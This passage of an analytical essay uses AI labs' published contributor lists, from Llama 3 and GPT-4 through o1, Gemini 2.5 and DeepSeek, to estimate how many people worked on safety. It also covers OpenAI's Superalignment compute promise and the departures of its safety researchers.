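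There are 321 other contributors, after removing two names that Meta printed twice, which makes 557 people in all. The time thresholds make it possible to put rough limits on how many were at work at once, something no other list in this period allows. Suppose that everyone worked full time on Llama 3 during the period for which they have credit. The lowest possible average is then

236 × 2/3 + 321 × 1/5 ≈ 222 people,

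and the highest, with every core contributor there throughout and every other contributor just short of the two-thirds mark, is

236 × 1 + 321 × 2/3 = 450 people.

The assumption is doubtful. Meta sets a minimum length of involvement for core contributors without saying how much of the working week it had to fill, so someone who gave Llama 3 one day a week from beginning to end might qualify. In that case even 222 would be too high as a minimum. On the other hand, the calculation undercounts by leaving out everyone below the one-fifth mark, including many of the people Meta thanks in the acknowledgments for "helpful contributions".

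A threshold like this probably works against safety testers in particular. Data engineers are needed early and for a long time, but red-teaming the finished model can only start late in the project. If a project lasts a year, a tester who joins for the last two months falls short of the one-fifth threshold, however important their findings are.

Senior management is mostly in the acknowledgments too. Meta thanks nine people there for their support, beginning with Mark Zuckerberg, and only one of them, Ahmad Al-Dahle, is also on the contributor lists. The people with the most authority barely appear in the GPT-4 credits either.

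#### What the main text adds

In their conclusion, Grattafiori and colleagues describe two organizational decisions, a subject they say technical papers rarely discuss. First, a separate team obtained and processed the pretraining data, with strong incentives to keep out material from the standard tests, because a model that has already seen the questions gets an inflated score. Second, only a small group of researchers who took no part in developing the model could carry out or see the human evaluations, in which people judge the model's answers.

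This is better evidence of independent testing than anything in the GPT-4 list, where builders and testers overlapped. But the purpose was to produce trustworthy scores, and the passage is not about safety tests. It also doesn't name the people in either group, so outsiders can't identify them among the 557.

The passage describes a modest kind of authority, since the evaluators could refuse a developer access to their results. The report is vaguer about the release. Meta published the models "following the positive outcomes" of its safety analyses, which implies that someone reviewed the analyses first. The report doesn't state who would have decided what to do if the outcomes had been bad, or whether the people who did the analyses had any say.

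### One tester on four lists

The differences are easier to see with a hypothetical employee who spends the last month of a twelve-month project trying to get harmful answers out of the model. The employee manages nobody and does no other work on the project.

| Report | What earns a place | Order of names | How the tester would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Work on a listed task | Alphabetical | Under "OpenAI adversarial testers" |
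| GPT-4V | Work on a listed task | Alphabetical | Perhaps nowhere, since the heading is for red teaming leaders |
| Gemini 1.0 | Impact and involvement, as Google judged them | Random, except for leads | As a contributor with no area |
| Llama 3 | At least one fifth of the project's runtime | By first name | Nowhere, since one month is 8% of the project |

If each lab had ten such testers, an outsider might count ten safety people at one lab and none at another. To correct for this, the outsider would need to know how many people each rule of credit leaves out, and no lab has published that.

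### Finding the Llama Guard group

When a contributor list doesn't show teams, an outsider can sometimes identify one by checking which names also appear on a paper about a narrower subject. The method assumes that people who recently wrote about a subject together probably work together, and that some of them also worked on the large model.

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a useful source on safety work at Meta, appeared on December 13, 2023, seven months before Llama 3.1. It describes a small model that labels a user's prompt or an assistant's reply in a conversation as safe or unsafe. Developers can use it as a filter around another model. The researchers trained the smallest Llama 2 model on examples that Meta's in-house red team had labeled, using categories such as violence, criminal planning and self-harm. Meta released a new version, Llama Guard 3, with Llama 3,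 so this safety work remained part of the project.

The paper has 11 authors, all affiliated with "GenAI at Meta". The next step is to look up each of them in both Llama 3 lists and in the acknowledgments. The Llama 2 author list helps check who had worked on Meta's main models before.

| Llama Guard author | Author of *Llama 2* | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hakan Inan | yes | Contributor |
| Kartikeya Upasani | no | Core contributor |
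| Jianfeng Chi | no | Core contributor |
| Rashi Rungta | yes | Not listed |
| Krithika Iyer | no | Core contributor |
| Yuning Mao | yes | Core contributor |
| Michael Tontchev | no | Not listed |
| Qing Hu | no | Not listed |
| Brian Fuller | yes | Not listed |
| Davide Testuggine | no | Contributor |
| Madian Khabsa | yes | Contributor |

Four of the 11 are core contributors to Llama 3, three are contributors and four are not listed. Inan, the safety paper's first author, is in the lower tier. Meta's tiers measure time on the project, so this is not a demotion. Someone who led the work on a filter might well have divided the year between several things.

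#### The false match

Software that allows for misspellings could easily report a fifth core contributor, because the name Qing He, on Llama 3's core list, differs by one letter from Qing Hu. But He and Hu are different surnames, both common, and nothing else connects the two people.

Stricter software does not solve the problem. Grattafiori and colleagues misspell Testuggine as "Testuginne" in their bibliography, which takes two changes to correct. A program that accepts one changed letter but not two would still merge two different people, and it would also split one person into two. Short names need an exact match or other evidence, such as a shared research subject, while long, unusual names can be matched despite a typing error or two.

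#### What the seven matches show

Seven people who built a safety filter at Meta in 2023 then worked on Llama 3 for at least a fifth of the project, four of them for at least two thirds. They probably belonged to a safety group, and that group was probably fairly closely involved with the main model. The lists do not prove either point. Any of the seven could have moved to other work in between, since Llama 3 had plenty of jobs for people who could fine-tune a model.

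The count of seven leaves out anyone who joined after December 2023 and anyone who worked on safety without writing papers, so it does not give the size of the group. Inan and colleagues mention that Meta red teamed its production models separately from the labeling for Llama Guard, but they do not name the people who did the red teaming. Matching authors would miss those people unless they had also published something.

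#### What the four missing names show

The absence of Rungta, Tontchev, Hu and Fuller has at least four possible explanations. They may have left Meta. They may have stayed and worked on something else, including other safety projects. They may have worked on Llama 3 for less than a fifth of the project's runtime. The list prints two names twice, so whoever compiled it may also have left these four out by mistake.

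The contributor lists do not establish that Meta lost four of its 11 safety researchers before Llama 3, though the count may suggest it. The case for a real change is slightly stronger for Rungta and Fuller, because *Llama 2* lists both as authors and the next report lists neither. Still, Meta changed its rule for credit between the two reports. *Llama 2* sorted people into leadership and contributor groups, and someone who made a short but important contribution might have qualified in 2023 and missed the cutoff in 2024. Showing that any of the four had left would require dated evidence from elsewhere, such as a later paper with a different affiliation or the person's own statement.

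Llama 3's bibliography also cites two Meta papers on CyberSecEval, a set of tests for whether a model writes insecure code or helps with cyberattacks. It lists each paper's first ten authors, 13 different people in all. Seven of them appear in the Llama 3 lists, six as core contributors. Together, this search and the Llama Guard search find 14 people with recent safety publications, about 2.5% of the 557. None of the 13 wrote the Llama Guard paper, which suggests that Meta had at least two safety groups, one for harmful content and one for cybersecurity.

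One of the 14 is Yue Li, a name common enough that the match could be a coincidence. The other 13 matches are more reliable, but the figure is still only a minimum estimate of Meta's safety staff, and probably a low one.

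## 2024: OpenAI's safety departures and the o1 credits

In 2024, OpenAI disbanded two teams that worked on the risks of future AI systems, and several of its safety researchers left. Some people told reporters what had gone wrong, and one former employee testified in court two years later. In September 2024, OpenAI published a contributor list for its model o1. Outsiders can therefore check the names on OpenAI's lists against other evidence, which was rarely possible with earlier lists.

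### The promise of 20%

In July 2023, four months after GPT-4 came out, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They gave themselves four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Existing methods such as RLHF depend on people judging what a model does, which they can't do reliably when the model is far more intelligent than they are. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher and then run it on vast amounts of computing power.

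The Superalignment team would need a lot of chips, and OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", so the amount would not grow with the company. It did not specify how the 20% would be spread over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source who said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

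Suppose a company has 10,000 chips in its first year and doubles its stock every year, reaching 80,000 in the fourth. Over the four years, it has 150,000 chip-years of computing (one chip-year is one chip running for a year).

| Reading of the promise | Chips in year 1 | Chips in year 4 | Chip-years in total | Share of all computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year of the original chips | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 1.3% |
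| 20% every year of the original chips | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 5.3% |
| 20% every year of all chips | 2,000 | 16,000 | 30,000 | 20% |

Safety researchers get 15 times as much computing power under the most generous reading as under the least generous. The third reading doesn't fit the announcement's wording, but many people would understand "20% of our computing power" that way.

OpenAI was also unclear about who would get the computing power. It promised the 20% to the problem of superintelligence alignment, called the new team its "chief basic research bet" on that problem, and expected many other teams to contribute. On a strict reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving the Superalignment team much less than 20%. Kahn and most people who followed the company seem to have taken the promise to be for the team. OpenAI described the team's work as additional to its existing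 work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, so training ChatGPT to refuse requests presumably should not count toward the 20%.

The announcement lists Leike and Sutskever as authors and "Leopold Aschenbrenner and others from the Superalignment team" as contributors, so it doesn't help outsiders work out who else was on the team.

### What the team received

Sutskever's departure became public on May 14, 2024, when Metz (2024), in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, reported that research director Jakub Pachocki would replace him as chief scientist. Three days later, Leike explained his own resignation in posts on X. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months. He also wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and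 that its research was becoming harder to do.

OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. An essay from early 2023 had put OpenAI's scalable alignment team at roughly seven people. If both figures are right and describe much the same group, the team more than tripled in about a year. Some of that growth probably came from transfers, because OpenAI had said that researchers from elsewhere in the company were joining.

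Half a dozen people who knew the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. They said OpenAI divided its computing among teams in a budget that it reviewed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra capacity, which the company called "flex" compute, but leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's requests for comment.

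Kahn's sources were all anonymous, and people close to a disbanded team may well share a grievance, but they spoke despite fearing for their jobs or their shares in the company. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back vested equity from former employees who criticized it. (Altman said he hadn't known about the clause and that OpenAI had never used it.) The claim that the team got much less than 20% therefore seems well supported, but Kahn doesn't report the share it did get.

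The sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the problems got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman and rehired him within days. Sutskever had voted for the firing and afterwards played no part in running the team. According to the sources, nobody else on the team had enough influence inside the company to win arguments about the team's computing. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, in which case the loss of Sutskever can't fully explain it.

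Contributor lists would not have revealed any of this. The GPT-4 list came out before the Superalignment team existed, and even a later list with Leike's title of "Alignment co-lead" would not have shown whether his team had 20% of the chips or 2%.

### OpenAI's replies

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on X. They thanked him, agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model, and argued for rigorous testing of the models under development. Kahn took this as a shift away from theoretical work on making future models safe. In the terms used for the GPT-4 list, this meant putting safety systems work and testing ahead of alignment research. A company could make that change without employing fewer safety people.

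In July 2024, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it still intended to honor its promise to give 20% of its computing resources to safety research. If not, they asked what percentage went to that research, according to the letter published by Senator Schatz's office. OpenAI replied that it would keep the promise, giving the 20% to safety-related research over multiple years, NDTV reports. On August 1, Altman wrote that OpenAI had committed the previous July to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company".

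The promise in the July 2023 announcement was for superintelligence alignment, but Altman's version covered safety in general, which would include the work on current models that the announcement had treated as separate. He also dropped the limit to computing OpenAI already had, so his version could amount to far more in total. Neither statement included a figure for the computing OpenAI had delivered, and outsiders can't test the new version any better than the old one. A company could get much of the way to 20% by classifying more of its ordinary post-training as safety.

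### From about 30 to about 16

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, gave an estimate of how many people had gone. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 staff had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.)

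That is a loss of 14 people, or 47%. Both headcounts are approximate, and with a group this small the percentage depends a lot on the rounding. The loss would be 36% if the true figures were 28 and 18, and 56% if they were 32 and 14.

Goldman names Sutskever, Leike and eight others who left, including John Schulman, a co-founder. Kokotajlo would be the eleventh if he counted himself, so his total of 14 requires at least three more departures. In May, Kahn had counted Sutskever, Leike and at least six other safety researchers from different teams, so a total of 14 by August is quite plausible.

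Kokotajlo's figure of 30 is harder to check because he did not publish a list. AGI safety was a field of work spread over several teams, so other people might have drawn the boundary elsewhere. He had also left OpenAI four months before he gave the figure of 16, and presumably relied on friends who still worked there. His figures describe how many of an original group remained, so they may leave out new recruits. They also don't cover the people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's current models.

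An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed debate about the risks. The spokesperson did not offer a competing count, although OpenAI could easily have produced one from its payroll. That is slight evidence that the estimate was not wildly wrong, but companies often refuse to discuss staff numbers.

Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated protest, though he did not claim to know everyone's reasons. He also complained of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about AGI risk, and said communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. If he is right, the people who stayed had lost some control over their own work, which a headcount would not show.

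### AGI Readiness and the Musk trial

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) treated his exit as the latest in a series. OpenAI also closed the AGI Readiness team, which had studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them.

One of its members, Rosie Campbell, testified about the closure in May 2026 as a witness for Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had sued the company for abandoning its charitable mission. According to the Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, she said OpenAI had let the team's members look for other jobs inside the company. She found none that would let her continue the work she cared about, so she left. An outsider who knew only that she had left could not have told whether she had resigned over the closure, lost her job, or had a better offer.

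The same report says Campbell heard at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would also disband the Superalignment team. That date is almost certainly wrong, because Fortune and other outlets reported the end of Superalignment in May 2024, within days of the event. Campbell may have misremembered, or the reporter may have conflated two events. Lying under oath carries legal penalties, but a news story from the week of an event is usually a better source for its date than testimony given two years later.

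The trial also produced claims about authority. Natasha McCauley, a member of the board that fired Altman, said in a recorded deposition that the directors doubted whether they could trust what he told them. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had wrongly told others that it did not need one. The lawyer put this to an expert on nonprofit governance, who answered that a board could not accept such conduct. The expert was assuming that the lawyer's account was true, so the answer is not evidence for it.

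Several defense witnesses rejected the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments, MLex reports, and the jury found for OpenAI's side. Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict does not settle whether the safety teams had enough staff or computing power. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers at the outset, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports.

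### The o1 contributions page

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Its contributions page has two parts, "Reasoning Research" and "Reasoning Technical Safety". The research part has 186 credits for 183 people, and the safety part has seven headings.

| Heading in the safety part | Names | Also in the research part |
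|---|---|---|
| o1 safety leads | 8 | 4 |
| Safety research | 14 | 4 |
| Safety infrastructure | 17 | 0 |
| Preparedness evaluations | 17 | 3 |
| External red teaming | 3 | 0 |
| Internal red teaming | 4 | 3 |
| Safety leadership | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 70 | 17 |

The 70 names probably belong to 69 people, since "Sam Toizer", one of the safety leads, and "Sam Toyer", listed under safety research, seem to be the same person. The spellings are close and both names are rare. Nobody else appears twice in the safety part, which might suggest that these are two people, but if whoever compiled the page was removing repeats, they would likely have missed one with a misspelled surname.

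The 17 shared names include Keren Gu-Lemberg, who has a hyphen in the research part and none in the safety part.

The whole o1 page has 256 credits for 235 people, or 1.09 each, compared with 2.92 each on the GPT-4 list. A count of names under a heading on the o1 page is therefore closer to a count of people, but the page shows less about what each person did. Somebody who did safety research and also spent a month red-teaming the model probably appears under only one of the two headings, so the four OpenAI employees listed for red teaming may not be the only ones who did it. OpenAI thanks its outside testers without naming any, although it had named testers for GPT-4 and GPT-4V.

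#### Integration or double counting?

Seventeen of the 69 people credited for safety work, about a quarter, also have a credit in the research part. The overlap could mean that safety researchers worked closely with the people building the model. It could also make the safety effort look bigger than it was, because the same person counts as both a builder and a safety worker. Both explanations are partly true, and how much each applies varies by heading.

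Half of the safety leads also worked on reasoning research, including Eric Wallace, who has the higher rank of "core contributor" there. This looks like real integration, since people who both lead a model's safety work and help build it can presumably influence its behavior from early on. The overlap among the internal red teamers is less welcome, because three of the four also helped build or lead the research and so were attacking their own work.

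Aleksander Madry, Lilian Weng and Mia Glaese are the three people in the overlap who are listed under safety leadership. All three also appear as "supporting leadership" in the research part, where only Glaese has another credit. The page shows that Madry and Weng held senior positions on both sides, but not that they did any reasoning research. Leaving those two out reduces the overlap from 17 people to 15.

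None of the 17 people credited under safety infrastructure appears in the research part. They include Madelaine Boyd, who led trust and safety engineering for GPT-4V, so this is probably the group that builds monitoring and filters for OpenAI's products. The GPT-4 list's division between model safety and trust and safety therefore seems to have lasted. Of the 17 people credited under preparedness evaluations, who tested for severe dangers, 14 have no research credit either. These testers look more independent of the people who built the model than most of GPT-4's testers did, although the sparing rule for assigning credit may exaggerate the difference.

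The double counting matters most for percentages. The safety part lists 69 of the page's 235 people, or 29%, but 17 of them also have research credits. Excluding those 17 lowers the share to 22%, and counting each as half a safety person makes it 26%.

All three figures are higher than the 16% in GPT-4V's safety division and the 18% that was the most reasonable estimate for GPT-4. But the o1 page has no part for pretraining, deployment, legal work or communications, all of which the GPT-4 list had. The higher figures therefore don't show that OpenAI put more of its people on safety in the year when so many safety researchers left. If OpenAI had added 100 people from those departments to the page, the safety share would have dropped from 29% to 21% with no change in the safety work. The 69 people also mostly worked on safety systems and tests, so their number is weak evidence of how many people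 did the long-term research that Kokotajlo was counting.

#### Executives and safety leaders

The o1 page comes closer than the GPT-4 list to identifying the people in charge. It lists eight people under "Executive Leadership", including Altman, Brockman, Murati and McGrew, but none of the seven safety leaders. OpenAI put the executives in the research part of the page and did not explain whether they had directed the research or only ran the company.

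Irina Kofman, one of the safety leaders, had been at OpenAI for less than a month when o1 came out. Goldman reported in late August that the company had just hired her from Meta to run strategic initiatives. A leadership credit may therefore reflect the position someone held when OpenAI compiled the page rather than a contribution to the model.

### Comparing GPT-4 with o1

Outsiders can compare two contributor lists to see who is missing from the later one. The GPT-4 list credits 26 people for "Model safety". Seven of them appear in the safety section of the o1 page: Johannes Heidecke, Joost Huizinga, Stephanie Lin, Andrea Vallone, Lilian Weng, Kai Xiao and Chong Zhang. Another six appear only in the research section, and 13 don't appear at all.

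These counts treat "Steph Lin" on the o1 page as Stephanie Lin and "Rapha Gontijo Lopes" as Rapha Gontijo-Lopes. The Reimar Leike on the o1 page is a different person from Jan Leike, who had resigned four months earlier.

The six who appear only under research had not necessarily given up safety work. Barret Zoph was GPT-4's "overall training lead" and Luke Metz its infrastructure lead, and both were also credited for model safety, though they had been model builders all along. Under the GPT-4 rules, people could be credited for each kind of work they did, while most people on the o1 page got only one credit.

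Without a comparison, it is hard to tell whether 13 missing out of 26 is unusually high. Outsiders can make the same count for other groups that worked on GPT-4, using the lists published by Achiam and colleagues and by OpenAI.

| Task on the GPT-4 list | People | On the o1 page | Missing | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code capability | 17 | 11 | 6 | 35% |
| Model safety | 26 | 13 | 13 | 50% |
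| Looking after the pretraining run | 24 | 10 | 14 | 58% |
| Foundational RLHF and InstructGPT work | 14 | 3 | 11 | 79% |

Half of the safety group is missing from the o1 page, which puts it in the middle of the groups. The pretraining group has a larger share missing, but the o1 page has no pretraining section, so those people could have stayed at OpenAI without being credited. The coding group is probably a better comparison, because code is close to what o1 was built to do. A smaller share of that group is missing, but it would have matched the safety group if only two or three more of its 17 members had been missing. With numbers this small, the lists don't show that people with a model safety credit were more likely than their colleagues to be missing from the o1 page.

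The last row stands out more because only three of the 14 people credited with the early work on RLHF and InstructGPT appear on the o1 page. Goldman reports that two of the missing 11, Leike and Jeff Wu, left OpenAI. But OpenAI gave this credit for past research, so some of the 14 may have moved on before GPT-4 was finished. This group also overlaps with the safety group, so the two aren't independent evidence.

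### Missing from the list, or from the company?

Someone missing from the o1 page may still have been at OpenAI, just as someone missing from the Llama 3 lists may still have been at Meta. They may, for example, have worked on policy, which has no heading on the o1 page.

For a few of the people involved, news stories and court records supply the dated evidence that the lists lack.

| Person | On the o1 page? | Evidence about employment |
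|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | No | Resigned in May 2024 |
| John Schulman | No | Reported to have left by August 2024 |
| Todor Markov | No | Reported to have left by August 2024; at Anthropic by April 2025 |
| Josh Achiam | No | Testified in May 2026 as OpenAI's "chief futurist" |
| Ilya Sutskever | Yes, as a foundational contributor | Departure announced in May 2024 |
| Jonathan Uesato | Yes, under preparedness evaluations | Reported to have left by August 2024 |

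The first four are all among the 13 missing people. For Leike, Schulman and Markov, absence from the page did coincide with leaving OpenAI. Markov's departure is particularly well documented because he signed a declaration for a group of former employees who supported Musk's lawsuit, and Fortune (2025) named his new employer in its coverage of the filing.

Achiam is the counterexample. Local News Matters describes his appearance at the Musk trial, 20 months after the o1 page came out. He could have left and returned, but much more likely he was at OpenAI throughout and did not work on o1. Counting him as a loss would have been a mistake that no one could have detected from either list. Each of the other nine would need a similar check before being counted as a departure.

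Someone who used the o1 page as a staff list for September 2024 would make the opposite error by counting Sutskever and Uesato as employees. Goldman's article names ten people who had left, including Leike, Sutskever and Uesato, and the last two have credits on the o1 page, which OpenAI published the following month. Sutskever's credit is for a "foundational" contribution, which was presumably an early one. Uesato may have finished his tests before leaving, or the article may be wrong about when he left.

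Comparing lists is still an easy way to decide whose career to look up. It works best for people in narrow, long-lasting jobs. Lama Ahmad, for example, led GPT-4's outside red teaming and is one of three people credited with the same work on o1, so she probably did that job for the whole period. The method hardly works for the long-term researchers, because they might never have worked on a released model. Three of the people on Goldman's list, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns and Steven Bills, are missing from the o1 page, but they might have been missing even if they had stayed.

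## 2025: very long author lists and missing ones

The credits in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published a month before the o1 page, are about as detailed as those for GPT-4. Since then, several labs have published lists of names without roles, and OpenAI's recent system cards don't list any names at the start.

### GPT-4o: a detailed list

GPT-4o handles speech and images as well as text. OpenAI named leads for work as narrow as the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into pieces for the model) and handling interruptions in conversation. A count of 417 authors includes four people twice under different spellings, such as Phil and Philippe Tillet. It also includes "Steve Lee" twice, because OpenAI listed that name twice in a row. Merging these duplicates leaves 412 people, or 413 if the two Steve Lees are different people.

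The "Preparedness, Safety, Policy" section of the GPT-4o list has 45 of the 412 people (11%), including four leads, for safety, audio safety, preparedness and red teaming. The share on the o1 page, a month later, was 29%, but that page leaves out most of the sales, legal and communications staff whom the GPT-4o list includes.

OpenAI separately credited 55 people with contributing to the system card, only 23 of whom are in the safety part. The 55 include a lawyer and several communications staff but not Johannes Heidecke, the safety lead. Outsiders who treated the list as the safety team would leave out its lead.

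The safety part also seems to omit some testers. Six of the system card's contributors who are not listed in that part wrote a software engineering test that year with Tejal Patwardhan, the preparedness lead: James Aung, Chan Jun Shern, Oliver Jaffe, Dane Sherburn, Giulio Starace and Marwan Aljubeh. They probably worked on GPT-4o's preparedness tests too. Counting everyone in either group gives 77 people, or 19%.

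### Gemini 2.5: 3,295 names and a hidden sentence

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists 3,295 authors under the heading "Contributors". The Gemini 1.0 report identified leads, core contributors and areas of work, but this one doesn't. Google describes the project as the work of "over 3000 individuals", including operations staff, and mentions safety and security among the areas they covered. It doesn't assign anybody to an area. Jilin Chen, the safety lead for Gemini 1.0, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, are both listed without titles.

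Gemini 2.5 gives all 3,295 contributors the same single credit, so an outsider can't find groups by building a table of people and tasks, as they could for GPT-4.

Google states that the order of the names is random, but the first letters of the first 43 people's first names spell "Gemini models can think and get back to you in a flash". (Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models.) That can't be an accident, so at least the start of the list is not random.

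The order of names isn't a ranking either. Gheorghe Comanici comes first because the first-name initials at the start of the list spell out a sentence beginning with G, and any bibliography that cites the report by its first author gives Comanici a prominence unrelated to the work. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, appears about ten names after the sentence ends.

An outsider can still look for safety researchers by matching names, as with the Llama Guard paper. Google's bibliography includes two 2025 papers on testing for severe dangers, one about stealth and situational awareness and the other about cyberattacks. Together, the two papers have 16 authors, and at least six are contributors to Gemini 2.5: Victoria Krakovna, Roland Zimmermann, Lewis Ho, Mikel Rodriguez, Raluca Ada Popa and Four Flynn.

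But the bibliography gives only initials, and a list this long makes false matches much more likely. The "Z. Wang" who co-wrote the stealth paper could be Zi Wang or Zifeng Wang, both listed as contributors, or somebody else.

The body of the report is more useful here than the list. In describing the safety tests, Google mentions a "GDM Cyber team" (GDM is Google DeepMind) that ran its own tests, and an External Safety Testing Program that passed outside researchers' findings to other teams. This is evidence that both groups existed, but not of their size or membership.

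### Lists without roles, cards without names

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad et al., 2025) lists more than 100 contributors alphabetically by surname, without roles. At least six of them were listed under safety in GPT-4o's credits, including Heidecke, whose name now comes between Jackie Hehir and Alec Helyar. Sandhini Agarwal and Lama Ahmad, who are also from that group, come first only because of their surnames.

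Carrying old labels forward like this works only for people who appear on an earlier, more detailed list and haven't changed jobs since, which rules out recent recruits.

Contributor lists from some Chinese companies cause other problems. *Seed1.8 Model Card* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, lists contributors alphabetically by first name, with a note that some names are aliases used inside the company. It doesn't mark which ones, so a search for a contributor's earlier papers could fail because the person never published under that name.

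*GLM-5V-Turbo* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese company Z.ai, still distinguishes 28 core contributors from 59 others. It lists each group in reverse alphabetical order, so Ziyang Pan comes first.

Common names are a worse problem across companies than within one. "Fan Yang" appears three times in the Gemini 1.0 list and again in the lists for Gemini 2.5, Seed1.8 and GLM-5V-Turbo. A program that matched names exactly would report that one person had moved from Google to ByteDance and then, within a month, to Z.ai.

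OpenAI's newest system cards give outsiders less to work with. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, opens without naming anybody. The title page of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) names only the company, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens straight into its change log and a summary of the safety findings.

| Lab | Document | Date | Number of names | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
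| OpenAI | GPT-4o system card | August 2024 | 412 | Many, with leads |
| OpenAI | o1 contributions page | September 2024 | 235 | Yes, seven for safety |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 report | Mid-2025 | 3,295 | None |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss model card | August 2025 | More than 100 | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 system card | December 2025 | None at the front | None at the front |
| ByteDance | Seed1.8 model card | March 2026 | More than 100 | None |
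| Z.ai | GLM-5V-Turbo report | April 2026 | 87 | Two tiers |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 system card | July 2026 | None on the title page | None on the title page |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra system card | September 2026 | None at the front | None at the front |

A model can have published credits even if the front page lists no names. The GPT-4o card has only "OpenAI" on its first page, with a footnote that directs readers to the full credits at the end. OpenAI put the credits for GPT-4V and o1 on separate web pages. Anyone claiming that a lab has stopped crediting people needs to check all of these places.

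Cards without names can still contain as much about how a lab works. OpenAI describes a monitoring system for Astra that alerts people who can stop a job running on the model. The detailed GPT-4 list had no comparable information. But OpenAI's description doesn't identify the people who receive the alerts or their manager.

### Why labs might drop the detail

Google suggests that it names so many people to acknowledge each contributor's hard work, but it doesn't explain why it dropped their roles. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld technical details of GPT-4 in 2023, but it published the contributors' tasks in the same report, so those reasons don't obviously apply to withholding names.

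The other explanations are guesses. The most common is that labs want to hide names from recruiters, which would explain OpenAI's cards better than Google's list of 3,295 people.

Fairness is a better explanation for Google's list. Deciding which of thousands of people count as core contributors would probably cause hundreds of arguments, and a single list in a supposedly random order avoids them. But it also gives someone who helped for a few weeks the same credit as someone who worked on the model for a year, which the person who worked longer may consider unfair.

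Labs may also withhold detailed contributor lists so that competitors can't learn how many people each lab has assigned to, say, long context or audio. But labs reveal some of this anyway when they advertise jobs.

A more mundane explanation is that it has become harder to decide whom to credit on a system card. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 updates an earlier card and describes the safety approach as largely unchanged, so much of the work behind it was presumably done for previous models. The Astra card had six entries in its change log by the end of September 2026, including new appendices on two other models and an agent product. Each addition would raise the question of whom to add to the credits.

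### The study of DeepSeek's authors

The best outside study built on author lists is about the careers of researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model, released in January 2025, came close to the best American models of the time. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined where the people who built R1 had trained. Their paper, for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, covers DeepSeek's five main papers from January 2024 to January 2025.

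The researchers first collected the names of all 223 credited authors. They looked each one up in OpenAlex, a free catalog of research publications, and found profiles for 211. The profiles list a person's papers, citations and past institutions, and the institution data was usable in 201 of them. The researchers then wrote programs to put each person's institutions in date order and sort the results into paths, such as China to the United States and back.

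| Finding | People | Share of the 201 |
|---|---|---|
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 | 55% |
| At a Chinese institution at some point | 197 | 98% |
| At an American institution at some point | 49 | 24% |
| At an American institution in 2025 | 15 | 7% |

Of the 49 researchers with experience in the United States, 31 had spent just one year there. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now produce leading AI researchers without American universities, and that the United States trains people who then leave.

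They also dispute the idea that DeepSeek's staff were inexperienced, comparing them with the 265 people listed as authors on OpenAI's o1 system card. Their evidence is mixed. The median DeepSeek author had an h-index of 7, against 6 for OpenAI (an h-index of 7 means seven papers with at least seven citations each). But the median DeepSeek author had fewer citations, 249 against 338, and DeepSeek's average citation count was about a quarter of OpenAI's. The comparison also depends on whom each company credits, because DeepSeek's lists include data annotators and business staff, who may never have published research elsewhere.

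#### How far to trust it

Zegart and Johnston disclose that 22 people had no usable data. The share of people who spent their whole career in China would be 50% if none of those 22 had done so and 60% if all of them had, so "about half or more" is a safe description.

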